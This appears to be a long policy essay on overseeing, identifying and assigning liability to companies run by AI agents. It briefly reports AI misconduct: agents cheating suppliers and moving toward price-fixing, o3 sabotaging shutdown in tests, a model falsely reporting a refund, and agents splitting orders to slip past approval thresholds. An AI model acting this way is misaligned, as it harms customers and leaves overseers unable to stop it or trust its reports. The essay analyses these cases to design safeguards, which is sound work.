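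He draws the line there because large corporations have more power over society. He still expects AI to be a more loyal manager than a person, because it would have no greed or ambition. The simulated businesses give this some support, since their agents cheated suppliers and customers but did not steal from the owner.

Size is a poor guide to physical danger, however, because a company with one robotaxi is tiny by these standards and can still injure a pedestrian. Rhee would also let a corporation with human directors own AI-managed LLCs, which would allow the taxi firm with 500 subsidiaries. A business with 12,000 employees might qualify by splitting into three LLCs, unless the limits count affiliated firms together.

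Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, instead proposes two companies. An AI runs the operating company, which signs contracts and owns assets. A holding company, controlled by a human, owns the operating company and serves as its director, with the right to veto its decisions and shut it down. Brensing, an independent researcher whose AGI Rights Project promotes the idea, is developing a pilot in Cyprus, where a company can be a director.

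The operating company's articles would forbid certain activities, such as developing weapons. The company would keep tamper-resistant logs of important decisions and publish quarterly reports, and outside auditors would review it every year. A crime, a serious security breach or a systematic departure from its purpose would suspend the AI immediately. Repeated complaints, or too little revenue to keep operating, would start an investigation.

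| What needs stopping | AI manager in a private partnership or LLC | AI-run company under a holding company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One decision | Nobody has a special veto, unless the owners agreed on one | The holding company can veto it |
| The AI manager | A majority of the other managers, partners or members can remove it | The holding company can suspend it and take over |
| AI management as such | The federal government can end the firm's licence to use AI | The holding company can dissolve the structure |
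| Weak point | There may be no other manager or member to vote | Everything depends on the person behind the holding company |

In Rhee's design, no contract could take away the owners' power to remove the AI. This would rule out the arrangement in which 1,000 members need 990 votes to change anything. But he counts votes by "non-AI legal persons" as well as by human beings. An LLC that leaves its decisions to software is arguably such a person, so a second AI-run company could vote on whether to remove the first company's AI.

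The two-tier design gives a human more power over individual decisions, but the human may not use it. If the AI makes every decision and the holding company's director only reads a quarterly report, the veto comes too late for most decisions. Some of the suspensions that Brensing calls automatic also depend on somebody noticing the violation. Software can detect a payment to a banned supplier, but it usually can't detect that a contract amounts to a crime.

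Brensing's proposal is also unusual in seeking cooperation between humans and AI more than human control, and it treats an arbitrary shutdown as a risk to guard against. A director who stops the AI without a transparent reason would face reputational and possibly legal consequences. This might protect a conscious AI, if one existed, but it could also make a director hesitate in an emergency. The design does not seem mainly intended to protect the public, since half of the operating company's net profit would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities.

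### Limits built into the system

Some controls work without anyone paying attention. A payment service can refuse any order above a fixed amount, or hold it until a person approves it. If an agent places 50 orders a day and only two exceed that amount, the director can study those two properly instead of skimming all 50. A law could also require the AI to stop when an authorised person tells it to, and to leave its accounts and open orders in a state that somebody else can take over.

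An agent can stay within these limits on amounts and access and still make an unlawful purchase. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse orders that would break the law. They worry about "AI henchmen", loyal agents that will commit crimes for their owners. Human subordinates sometimes refuse or report illegal orders, and a company staffed by henchmen would lose that protection. Law-following agents would have legal duties but no rights or legal personhood, so the proposal is compatible with the US state bans on AI personhood.

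An AI agent that knows the law will not necessarily follow it. Claude Opus 5 moved towards price-fixing in a simulation even after recognising that it might be illegal. The law is also often unclear. An agent would be of little use to a business if it refused everything doubtful, but it would offer little protection if it accepted anything with an arguable defence. An owner who dislikes the refusals could switch to a model without them, unless the law required every self-driving corporation to use a law-following agent.

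### One purchase order

Suppose a taxi company with 50 self-driving cars needs brake pads. Its agent may spend up to £25,000 on one order and £60,000 a month, and a human manager has to approve any order above £10,000.

1. The agent finds 60 sets at £200 each, but they lack the safety approval that the law requires. Because it is a law-following agent, it rejects them and finds approved pads at £400 a set, or £24,000 in total.
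2. The payment software, which the agent cannot alter, checks the caps. The company has already spent £30,000 this month, so the order would bring the total to £54,000. Both figures are within the limits.
3. The same software looks for duplicates and finds that the agent ordered 30 sets nine days ago. The agent had forgotten. It cuts the new order to 30 sets, which cost £12,000.
4. The order is still above £10,000, so it goes to the manager. She compares it with the supplier's original invoice and sees that the bank account is different. She phones the supplier, learns that a fraudster sent the new account details, and corrects them before approving the payment.
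5. The payment goes out. If the manager shuts the agent down that afternoon, the software blocks further payments, but cars with passengers have to finish their trips first, and somebody has to receive the pads.

The order is within the spending caps, so they stop nothing, but the legal check, the duplicate check and the manager each catch a mistake that the others would miss. The manager spots the fraud because she looks at the invoice itself. If she had seen only the agent's summary, she would probably have approved the payment.

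The chain has gaps too. The agent could have avoided the manager by dividing the original £24,000 into three orders of £8,000. An agent trying to get the cars repaired quickly may do this just because it has learned that small orders go through faster. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total of all orders to the same supplier over, say, a week. An email accepting the supplier's offer may also bind the company before any payment software is involved, so the agent's orders have to pass the same checks as its payments.

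### What share trading learned

Financial regulators have dealt with fast automated decisions for years. The US broker Knight Capital installed new trading software but left an old program on one of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, that server repeatedly sent orders it had already filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million and survived only because investors rescued it.

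Knight had people in charge all morning, but it needed a limit that worked without them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described in a 2013 order how the safeguards had failed. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Knight had a $2 million position limit on one of its accounts but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers too.

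The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. It also required a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, and found the chief executive's certification inadequate. The rule leaves most of the detail to brokers. US regulations place heavier testing duties on exchanges and similar platforms than on brokers.

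EU rules that took effect in 2018 are more specific. A firm must test a trading algorithm outside the live market before using it. The firm must also set limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and have a "kill" function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Alerts must reach the people monitoring the trading within five seconds of a problem. After a set number of repeated trades, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. That last requirement would probably have stopped Knight's server early.

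Similar rules would be much harder to write for a whole company. Every share order has a quantity and a price, which can be compared with the current market price. There is no such reference for a lease or a dismissal. In trading, harm is also more closely tied to the amount of money at stake. By contrast, the agents at Anthropic's office shop nearly agreed to an illegal onion contract worth $260, which no sensible spending cap would have blocked.

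Stopping is also simpler in trading. A broker that cancels its unexecuted orders may be left with shares it doesn't want, but it can sell them. A company that stops operating still has staff expecting wages and customers expecting deliveries. Regulators could start by requiring built-in limits in the parts of a business that most resemble trading, such as payments, inventory orders and automated price changes, and keep people in charge of the rest.

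### Duties the law already imposes

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has generally given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when they have given explicit consent. In 2023, the EU's highest court made it harder to avoid this rule by using a human figurehead. It held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally refuses the loan.

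The AI Act's Article 14 goes further for high-risk uses such as hiring, although the duty won't apply to them until December 2027. It requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is running. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Brensing expects an AI-run operating company to count as high-risk and says the holding structure would satisfy the oversight requirement. Both claims look doubtful, because the Act regulates particular uses rather than the running of a company, and a director who reads quarterly reports couldn't intervene while an agent was interviewing a job applicant.

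California has passed a narrower law that bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 (TechRadar, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said before the signing that it would be the first such law in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026).

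If the employer relies primarily on the system, a human must corroborate its output, and the employer can't use any output that the reviewer finds misleading or can't confirm. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the employee must also receive a written notice that discloses this and names a contact. The employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

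Accounts differ on how much work the reviewer has to do. TechRadar writes that reviewers must bring their own evidence, but National Law Review says they may use either the information underlying the output or other support, such as personnel records or witness interviews. A manager could therefore confirm a dismissal for lateness from the same time records that the AI used. That check would catch a counting error by the AI, but not wrong times recorded by a faulty clock.

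Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes his objection that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using the most innocuous tools. That version would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and protected independent contractors. The new law leaves these out, so it would not stop an agent from hiring staff and assigning their work without human review.

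Even so, a fully self-driving corporation with employees in California would need a person to review the case before it dismissed any of them, as Andon Labs' staff did when the shop's agent recommended a dismissal. The law doesn't require that person to be a director, so the company could have no humans on its board and pay an outside reviewer for each case. A reviewer who depended on the company for work would have some reason to approve the dismissals its software recommended.

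## How could regulators identify and watch companies run by AI?

A regulator can enforce rules on automated dismissals or human oversight only if it knows which companies leave decisions to software. Company registers list directors and sometimes owners, but no national register appears to record whether an AI makes the decisions. Several legal experts say in CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* that Argentina would be the first country to create a legal category for companies run by AI, which suggests that no other country has such a category to register.

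Wyoming comes closest to an exception. A DAO that registers there as an LLC has to show in its name that it is a DAO and identify the smart contracts that help run it. But Wyoming wrote that rule for fixed code, and a founder can avoid it by registering an ordinary LLC.

Argentina's bill would put a label in the names of such companies. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, cited in iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, found that the original text let AI agents replace people on the board. The government now wants each company to have a responsible human, which would give creditors someone to pursue, but a list of directors would then show that person's name and not the software that makes the decisions.

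### Looking for the beneficial owner

Ownership rules try to find the human beneficial owner behind a company. In *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (2026), Andrés Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, describes the steps that international anti-money-laundering standards set for banks. The bank first looks for anyone with 25% of the shares. If it finds nobody, or has doubts, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means. If that fails too, it names the senior manager.

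Suppose five friends each own 20% of a robotaxi company and leave every decision to software. None of them reaches 25% or controls the company by other means, and the only senior manager is the software. After following all the steps, the bank has no person's name to record, even though the company has five human owners.

In the Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025), Knobel describes four ways AI could complicate the search for a company's real owner. A person might use AI to forge an identity and register a company under it, much like hiring a nominee, someone who lends their name to hide the real owner. They might also have AI register companies in bulk, as agents already do with shelf companies. In both cases a human still gives the orders, so investigators have somebody to find.

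The other two cases are harder. A person may register a company and let an AI control it, or an AI may register and control a company by itself. Knobel is concerned with software whose decisions even its developers can't reliably predict, because a founder who only paid for it may have no real influence over what the company does. He excludes simple automation, since someone who programs a company to buy gold below a set price still controls it.

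He probably concedes too much about a founder who keeps the shares. The standard definition covers anyone who owns *or* controls a company, and a sole shareholder can usually replace the software even if she doesn't understand it. The gap is more serious for companies with scattered owners or with no human owner at all, like the LLC with no members.

When two companies own each other, no human appears in the chain of ownership. Investigators can still identify the founder if he signs the contracts and manages the bank accounts, but they may not find anyone if an AI does those things.

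Knobel proposes counting people who benefit from a company as beneficial owners, as Colombia already does with people entitled to dividends. This would identify the five friends, but not a founder who acted out of curiosity and takes nothing from the company. The law would also need to define "benefit" carefully, since a company's landlord benefits from it too.

### What the US and UK registers check

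In 2021, the United States passed a law creating a national ownership register, and the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report to it. In March 2025, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only certain foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware and Wyoming ask an LLC's founder for little more than the company's name and its registered agent's details. A Delaware LLC run by software can therefore be missing from every government list of owners, and its bank may have more information about it than the state does.

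Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Its incorporation form asks for the name and address of each initial shareholder, according to ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025). Since 18 November 2025, new directors have also had to prove their identity, online or through an authorised agent such as an accountant. Existing directors got a one-year transition period. Similar checks apply to "people with significant control", roughly the British term for beneficial owners.

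The British checks make it much harder to register an invented director, but they show only that the director is a real person. A shop owner who approves everything her AI agents propose would pass them easily.

In ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, Knobel proposes that every company have at least one verified human who is liable for it. That person would appear in person at an official agency when the company is formed, and officials would check again whenever its ownership changed, because an AI could otherwise buy a shelf company. He would suspend online registration until officials can reliably detect AI-generated video.

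EU countries couldn't easily introduce in-person checks on their own, because an EU directive requires them to offer online formation for private limited companies. Such checks also wouldn't stop an AI that paid somebody to attend. Knobel accepts this as long as that person is liable. A separate bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would likewise combine automated companies with identification of beneficial owners and a federal network of registers.

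### Thin and thick identity

A regulator can know who owns a company without knowing which company an AI was acting for. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identity for AIs. *Thin identity* ties each act of an AI to a human who can be held responsible for it. *Thick identity* sorts AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals.

They argue that thin identity isn't enough because the human often can't prevent the harm. If a supermarket employee attacks someone, the law may hold the employer liable for careless hiring, but it also punishes the employee, who knew about the attack in advance and could have stopped it. An owner who tried to monitor every decision of an AI agent would lose most of the benefit of using one. The law therefore needs a way to deter the agent itself with penalties, and it has to penalize the right agent.

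They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the difficulty. Anna always gets the blame, so if Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna may even confess to protect Betty, and only punishing both will work. A court would have to know whether two AIs share a goal before deciding whether to treat them as one.

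An AI agent's identity is very hard to establish. Copies of an agent may exist for only a few minutes. An agent may receive new model weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original is left. Two agents can also behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### How an A-corp works

The A-corp, or algorithmic corporation, is meant to supply both kinds of identity. Humans own it and AIs run it. The law never has to decide what counts as one AI, only which company's digital key the AI used:

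1. A founder registers the A-corp, discloses its owners and receives a unique number. A later change of ownership takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a private key, which lets it sign contracts and spend the company's money.
3. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. One may compare prices but not buy anything, while another may spend up to $100.
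4. A supplier's software checks the token against a public register in a fraction of a second. An order above the limit fails, just as a card payment does.
5. Each signed act leaves a record that leads from the token to the manager's key, the company and its human owners.

Everything signed with a company's digital credentials counts as the company's own act, so it can't claim that a rogue agent exceeded its authority. Web browsers already use similar technology to check that a website is genuine.

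These records would be much more useful for tracing purchases than accidents or break-ins. A robotaxi can hit a pedestrian without having signed anything, and an agent that enters a network with a default password doesn't need to show its token. Investigators would still need number plates, network records or witnesses to link the act to an A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, partly because accident victims never choose whom they deal with and some customers prefer not to ask questions. They would eventually require AI agents to present credentials when making transactions, and businesses to check those credentials.

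### Would AIs sort themselves into companies?

The A-corp's solution to thin identity needs a law and existing technology, but its solution to thick identity depends on a prediction about how AIs will behave.

The prediction starts from agents' need for money and computing power, which the A-corp holds. A manager that gives full access to an AI with different goals may lose everything and have no legal remedy, so it should share broad powers only with AIs whose goals match its own. For example, one agent might be trying to book its user a flight to Istanbul while another is trying to book a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent holds the key, it might let the other arrange a car to the airport but not buy the flight.

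Managers will sometimes misjudge this. When they do, their companies should run out of money, leaving mostly companies whose AIs work towards the same goals. Arbel and colleagues call A-corps "markets for personal identity".

In an interactive simulation, language models respond to changing legal payoffs. This supports the assumption that AIs react to incentives, but it doesn't show that groups of AIs would sort themselves by goal. The business trials give reason to doubt that they would. Claudius, which ran Anthropic's shop, was easy to fool, and an agent like it might give its key to an impostor.

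Bankruptcy would eventually remove such managers, but only after creditors had lost money. It wouldn't remove them if a parent company covered the losses, as Andon Labs has presumably done for its café.

An AI agent may see a copy of itself as a partner or as a competitor. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies, but a result that depends on a sentence in the prompt is weak evidence of a stable goal.

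Two A-corps run by copies of the same model with a shared goal would resemble the cooperating twins. One could take the risks while the other kept the money, and they would still be registered as two separate companies. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, but LoPucki found that registration can be very cheap. Regulators would need to look for companies with the same owner, the same model and frequent payments between them.

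If two A-corps merged, the survivor would take on both companies' property and debts, as in an ordinary merger. A less visible problem is that one A-corp may give tokens to another, which could let the same AI set prices for two supposed competitors without a merger.

An A-corp keeps its number, property and debts when its model changes, as creditors need it to, but its goals may change. If Luna ran an A-corp and Andon Labs replaced Luna's model, the new manager would inherit a reputation it hadn't earned. A register could reduce this problem by recording the date of each model change.

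The owner also weakens the AI's incentive to protect the company's money. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner who dislikes how the AI uses the assets could take them all as dividends and wind up the company. If the AI expects this, saving money may do little to advance its goals.

They also consider the objection that A-corps would give resources to an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that a court can more easily find and confiscate resources held by a registered company. That helps only if the court acts before the AI moves the resources.

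### Tools for watching a company

Regulators could begin monitoring without A-corps. Each tool in the table covers something different, and a dishonest company could avoid any one of them.

| Tool | Who holds the data | What it would reveal | How a company might evade it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identifiers | The developer or a public register | Which system acted, and for whom | Leave the identifier off or use someone else's |
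| Company register | The state | Owners, directors and, if the law required it, AI control | Name a figurehead |
| Activity logs | The company, and often the model's provider | What the agent did and the reasons it wrote down | Keep partial logs or run its own model |
| Incident reports | The regulator | The same failure at several companies | Not report |
| Outside audits | The auditor and the company | Differences between the records and what happened | Choose a lenient auditor or withhold records |
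| Bank and payment checks | Banks and payment firms | Owners and movements of money | Use a nominee or another company's account |

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers for individual running copies of an AI. The paper compares these to the identifier for a particular Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other aircraft of the same type. An investigator could use an AI's identifier to learn whom to contact about shutting it down. Arbel suggested to CNA that Argentina's bill should give AI agents a digital ID. Dishonest companies would have little reason to use an ID unless banks and suppliers refused to deal with agents that lacked one.

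Logs can be wrong if the agent writing them is unreliable, so a regulator should compare them with records that the agent can't edit. If an agent falsely claims to have paid a refund, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in a simulation, its emails will support the claim but the bank's records will show no payment.

Incident reports could reveal a pattern that no single customer can see. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It would not require an AI-run shop to report that it had withheld 300 refunds. A rule for AI-run companies could cover payments to fraudsters, breaches of labour law and emergency shutdowns. Because companies have a reason not to report their own incidents, the regulator would also need complaints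 from staff and customers.

Auditors can examine decisions that nobody has complained about, but they have to choose enough of them at random. If 1% of a company's refund decisions are unlawful, an auditor who reads 50 has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If the company picks the 50, the chance may be close to zero.

Banks can restrict a company as well as monitor it, because a company without an account will struggle to pay its rent. Some countries make banks compare what they learn about a customer's owners with the central register and report any discrepancies, according to Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation*. A bank could also ask who can change the AI's instructions and who can stop its payments. It would learn more about who controls the company from those answers than from a list of shareholders.

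But errors in a register can spread. If a bank's software relies on a false entry, it may approve the same figurehead for a hundred companies. Open Ownership's *Predictions and facts* argues that accurate registers become more important as opaque computer models influence more decisions.

### Recent audit measures cover developers

Recent efforts to check the companies that develop AI include Illinois's audit law, California's register of AI auditors and the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

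These measures don't address the companies that AI runs. An auditor could approve the way Google tests Gemini without learning that Gemini manages a café in Stockholm, let alone whether the café pays its staff correctly. Audits of developers could help indirectly, because a developer that hosts a model may see the same failure at hundreds of businesses. These audits would help much less when a company downloads a model and runs it itself.

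### Privacy and trade secrets

In 2022, the EU's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to ownership registers, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Knobel considers such arguments a misuse of privacy. His ACAMS Today article cites a 2025 index of more than 140 jurisdictions, only a few of which had public registers of beneficial owners. A supplier in a country without a public register may not be able to find out whether any human owns or controls its customer.

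Arbel and colleagues suggest a compromise modelled on credit cards. A shop can see that a card is valid, but only the bank knows the cardholder's details, which it discloses when the law requires. An A-corp's credential could similarly identify the company and leave the name of the human behind it out of ordinary transactions. This is in tension with their requirement that A-corps disclose their owners when they register, so the register would have to restrict who can look up the names.

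They would also let the register show what each agent may do, such as commit the company to at most $10,000. A supplier who could read that limit would know how high to push the price. A safer register would show only whether a particular order is within the agent's authority.

Activity logs are even more sensitive. An agent that manages staff may record why someone was off sick, and its notes may contain supplier prices or product plans. Regulators could require companies to keep the logs for a fixed period but hand them over only during an investigation. Auditors would need access more often, so they would have to be under a duty of confidentiality.

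The full A-corp proposal might reduce privacy most for people who don't run a business. An AI assistant would need an A-corp's credentials to buy its user a plane ticket, even though the user could buy the same ticket without them. Limiting the requirement to high-risk fields would exempt the traveller's assistant, but it would probably also exempt a shop like Andon Market, unless the rule covered agents that employ people.

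## Who should pay when a company run by AI causes harm?

A pedestrian injured by a robotaxi may receive nothing even if she knows which company operated it. She may have to prove that somebody was careless, and if she wins, she still has to collect the damages from a company that may own little besides one car.

### Strict liability or negligence?

Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. If a robotaxi with good brakes and well-tested software still hits a cyclist, the company would probably owe nothing under negligence but would owe full damages under strict liability.

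Armour and Eidenmüller favour strict liability for algorithmic failure, partly because negligence would often leave victims without compensation. Courts would also find it very hard to decide how much care is reasonable. And negligence does not control what economists call the activity level, such as how many cars a company runs and how far they drive. A company that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, every additional mile adds to its expected costs. Armour and Eidenmüller accept that this discourages innovation, and leave each country to decide how much risk to take.

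In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's agents. Strict liability would make a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, even though much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. The developer might then hold back a model that does more good than harm. Under negligence, a court can consider these wider benefits when deciding whether the developer acted reasonably. The argument is weaker for a robotaxi company, because most of the benefit goes to passengers who pay for their rides.

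Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something much like a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. For the worst behaviour, his version of negligence would be fairly close to strict liability.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that unpredictable AI is less new to courts than many legal scholars assume. Courts already hear malpractice cases in which nobody can be sure how a treatment affected the patient. He wants targeted changes to existing law instead of a new regime. He also distinguishes people who choose to use an AI, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from people who have no say, such as a hospital patient who doesn't know AI is involved. A pedestrian hit by such a car has no more say than the patient, which makes it harder to justify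 leaving her with the loss.

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, doubts that strict liability for all AI makes sense, because the risks vary so much from one use to another. He accepts that it may suit particular applications, with driving through a city a much stronger candidate than selling T-shirts.

Negligence also becomes harder to apply when no human makes the decisions. A company's liability traditionally starts with a person's wrongful act, which the law then attributes to the company, and a fully self-driving corporation may have no such person. Petrin (2026), in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, would instead ask whether the company as a whole met an objective standard of care. Some US courts have done something similar by adding together what several employees did or knew. Under Petrin's test, a judge could find that a taxi company should have repaired a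 car's brakes without deciding who should have ordered the repair. Petrin prefers duties of this kind to strict liability or legal personality for AI, though they would not help a cyclist hit by a well-maintained car.

### Should the developer pay?

The developer of an AI often has more money than the company using it, and can fix a fault for all its customers at once. In *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Petrin (2019) predicted, but did not recommend, that once AI replaced managers entirely, a system like product liability would probably replace managers' personal liability. Under that system, the company and its shareholders would sue the developer, so an injured pedestrian would need a separate right to sue.

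Armour and Eidenmüller would hold the company that uses the AI liable, even if it bought the software from somebody else. The company decides how to configure and deploy its algorithms and keeps the benefits, so they think it can probably prevent failures at the lowest cost. They add that courts could make the developer pay only by overriding the limits on liability in its contract with the company. That is a fair objection when the company sues the developer, because the company signed the contract, but an injured outsider, such as a pedestrian, never agreed to those limits.

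For self-driving cars, however, Armour and Eidenmüller think the manufacturer can prevent accidents most cheaply. A robotaxi business might therefore need both rules. If the driving software misjudges a wet road, the manufacturer is better placed to prevent the next crash. If the software that manages the business postpones a brake repair to save money, Armour and Eidenmüller would hold the company responsible.

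When a language model manages a company, it is less clear that the company can prevent bad management more cheaply than anyone else. An owner who rents a model can cap its spending and choose its instructions, but she usually can't retrain it. In the simulated vending businesses, models with the same instructions treated customers and suppliers very differently, and the models' developers had much more influence over those differences than an owner would.

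Petrin now wants to consider everyone who develops or deploys an AI as potentially liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility based on how the user and the AI agent worked together. If the agent was purely a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings would apply. If the two planned together, courts would use a test of control from the law on independent contractors. A fully self-driving corporation has no user planning alongside the agent, so much of the harm it caused would probably fall into a separate category, "autonomous drift".

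A dispute between the company and the developer could delay the victim's compensation for years. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 avoids this delay for self-driving cars by requiring the car's insurer to pay the victim first. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer.

### A company with too little to lose

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. Taxi owners took advantage of this long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man run down by a New York taxi sued Carlton, a shareholder in ten companies that had two cabs each. Each cab carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. New York's highest court held that dividing the business this way and carrying so little insurance were not enough to make Carlton pay personally.

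Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay if the shareholders have abused the company form. Armour and Eidenmüller think this does not help with ordinary accidents that involve no such abuse. The A-corp would not solve the problem either. Arbel and colleagues want it to pay damages from its own assets, with its owners also responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The threat of damages would therefore deter the AI only up to the value of those assets.

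Suppose a robotaxi subsidiary has $200,000 in assets and pays its $80,000 annual operating profit to its parent as a dividend. Each year it has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. One crash can cost far more than that. In 2025, a Florida jury set compensatory damages at $129 million after a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot killed one person and seriously injured another.

The expected harm is $100,000 a year, $20,000 more than the profit, so the business costs society $20,000 a year on average. But the company can lose only its $200,000, and a 1% chance of losing that costs it $2,000 a year on average, so the business looks very profitable to its parent.

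The company could halve the risk by spending $20,000 a year on better maintenance. Expected harm would fall by $50,000, and the business would become worth running, because $10,000 of the profit would be left after subtracting the cost of maintenance and the remaining $50,000 of expected harm. But the company itself would save only $1,000, so software that maximises profit will not spend the $20,000.

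Switching to a negligence rule would barely change this. A company that skips a $20,000 precaution worth $50,000 is clearly careless, so it would be liable for a crash, but it still could not lose more than $200,000. If it took the precaution, it would owe nothing for the accidents that remained, but the full $2,000 it saved would still be only a tenth of what the precaution cost.

### Putting more money behind the company

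A legislature could make the company hold more capital, require it to buy insurance, or make its shareholders pay any damages it can't. The table applies these remedies to the robotaxi subsidiary under strict liability. "Pro rata" means each shareholder owes a share of the unpaid damages proportional to their shareholding.

| Rule | Money available for a $10 million claim | What the $20,000 precaution saves the company and its owners | Is it worth taking? |
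| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability alone | $200,000 | $1,000 | No |
| Minimum capital of $1 million | $1 million | $5,000 | No |
| Full insurance, if the insurer can check the precaution | $10 million | $50,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, if the insurer can't check it | $10 million | Nothing | No |
| Pro rata liability, if the owners can pay | $10 million | $50,000 | Yes |
| Pro rata liability, if the owners have no other assets | $200,000 | $1,000 | No |

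#### Minimum capital

With $1 million of capital, the company would still leave $9 million of the damages unpaid. It would need at least $4 million of capital for the precaution to pay for itself, because 0.5% of $4 million is $20,000. If the parent lost returns of 3% a year by tying up the additional $3.8 million, that would cost it $114,000 a year, more than the company's profit.

Actual requirements are far lower. A German GmbH, for example, needs share capital of €25,000. Armour and Eidenmüller reject a very high minimum because it would keep out new businesses. They add that a company in trouble may already have lost its capital by the time its creditors need it. An owner could also drain the money, say by having the subsidiary pay the parent for "management services", unless the law restricted such payments.

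#### Compulsory insurance

The robotaxi subsidiary would not choose to buy full insurance, because a fair premium, equal to the expected claims, would be $100,000 a year, and the insurance would save the company an expected loss of only $2,000. The insurance would therefore have to be compulsory.

If the insurer can check that a company does the maintenance, it can halve the premium from $100,000 to $50,000. The company then pays $20,000 for maintenance and $50,000 for insurance, which leaves $10,000 of the $80,000 it earned before these expenses. Without the maintenance, it would pay the full premium and lose $20,000.

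If the insurer can't check whether companies do maintenance, it has to charge them all the same premium. No company then gains by spending money on maintenance, so the insurer has to assume that none will and charge $100,000. At that price the company closes, even though it would have been worth keeping open if run more safely. Real premiums also include the insurer's costs and profit. If these added more than $10,000 to the $50,000 premium, even the careful company would lose money.

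Partial insurance can be enough to change the company's behaviour. California makes manufacturers of driverless cars show that they can pay $5 million in damages. If our subsidiary had to insure itself for that amount, taking the precaution would cut a fair premium from $50,000 to $25,000, a saving just large enough to justify the precaution. Victims of a $10 million accident would still be $4.8 million short.

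Armour and Eidenmüller would rather require companies run by AI to buy insurance than to hold more capital. The minimum cover could depend on the company's line of business. They expect private insurers to judge the risks better than officials and to reward safe companies with lower premiums.

A dishonest company could let its policy lapse after registration or lie about how far its cars drive. The law would therefore have to require the insurer to tell the registrar when cover ended, and to pay victims even if the company had lied.

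#### Liability for shareholders

Under pro rata liability, the company's $200,000 goes to the victims first. The shareholders owe the remaining $9.8 million, so a 10% owner owes $980,000. She owes no more than that even if another shareholder can't pay. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed this rule in 1991 for harm caused by companies in general, and Armour and Eidenmüller suggest it as an alternative to insurance for self-driving corporations.

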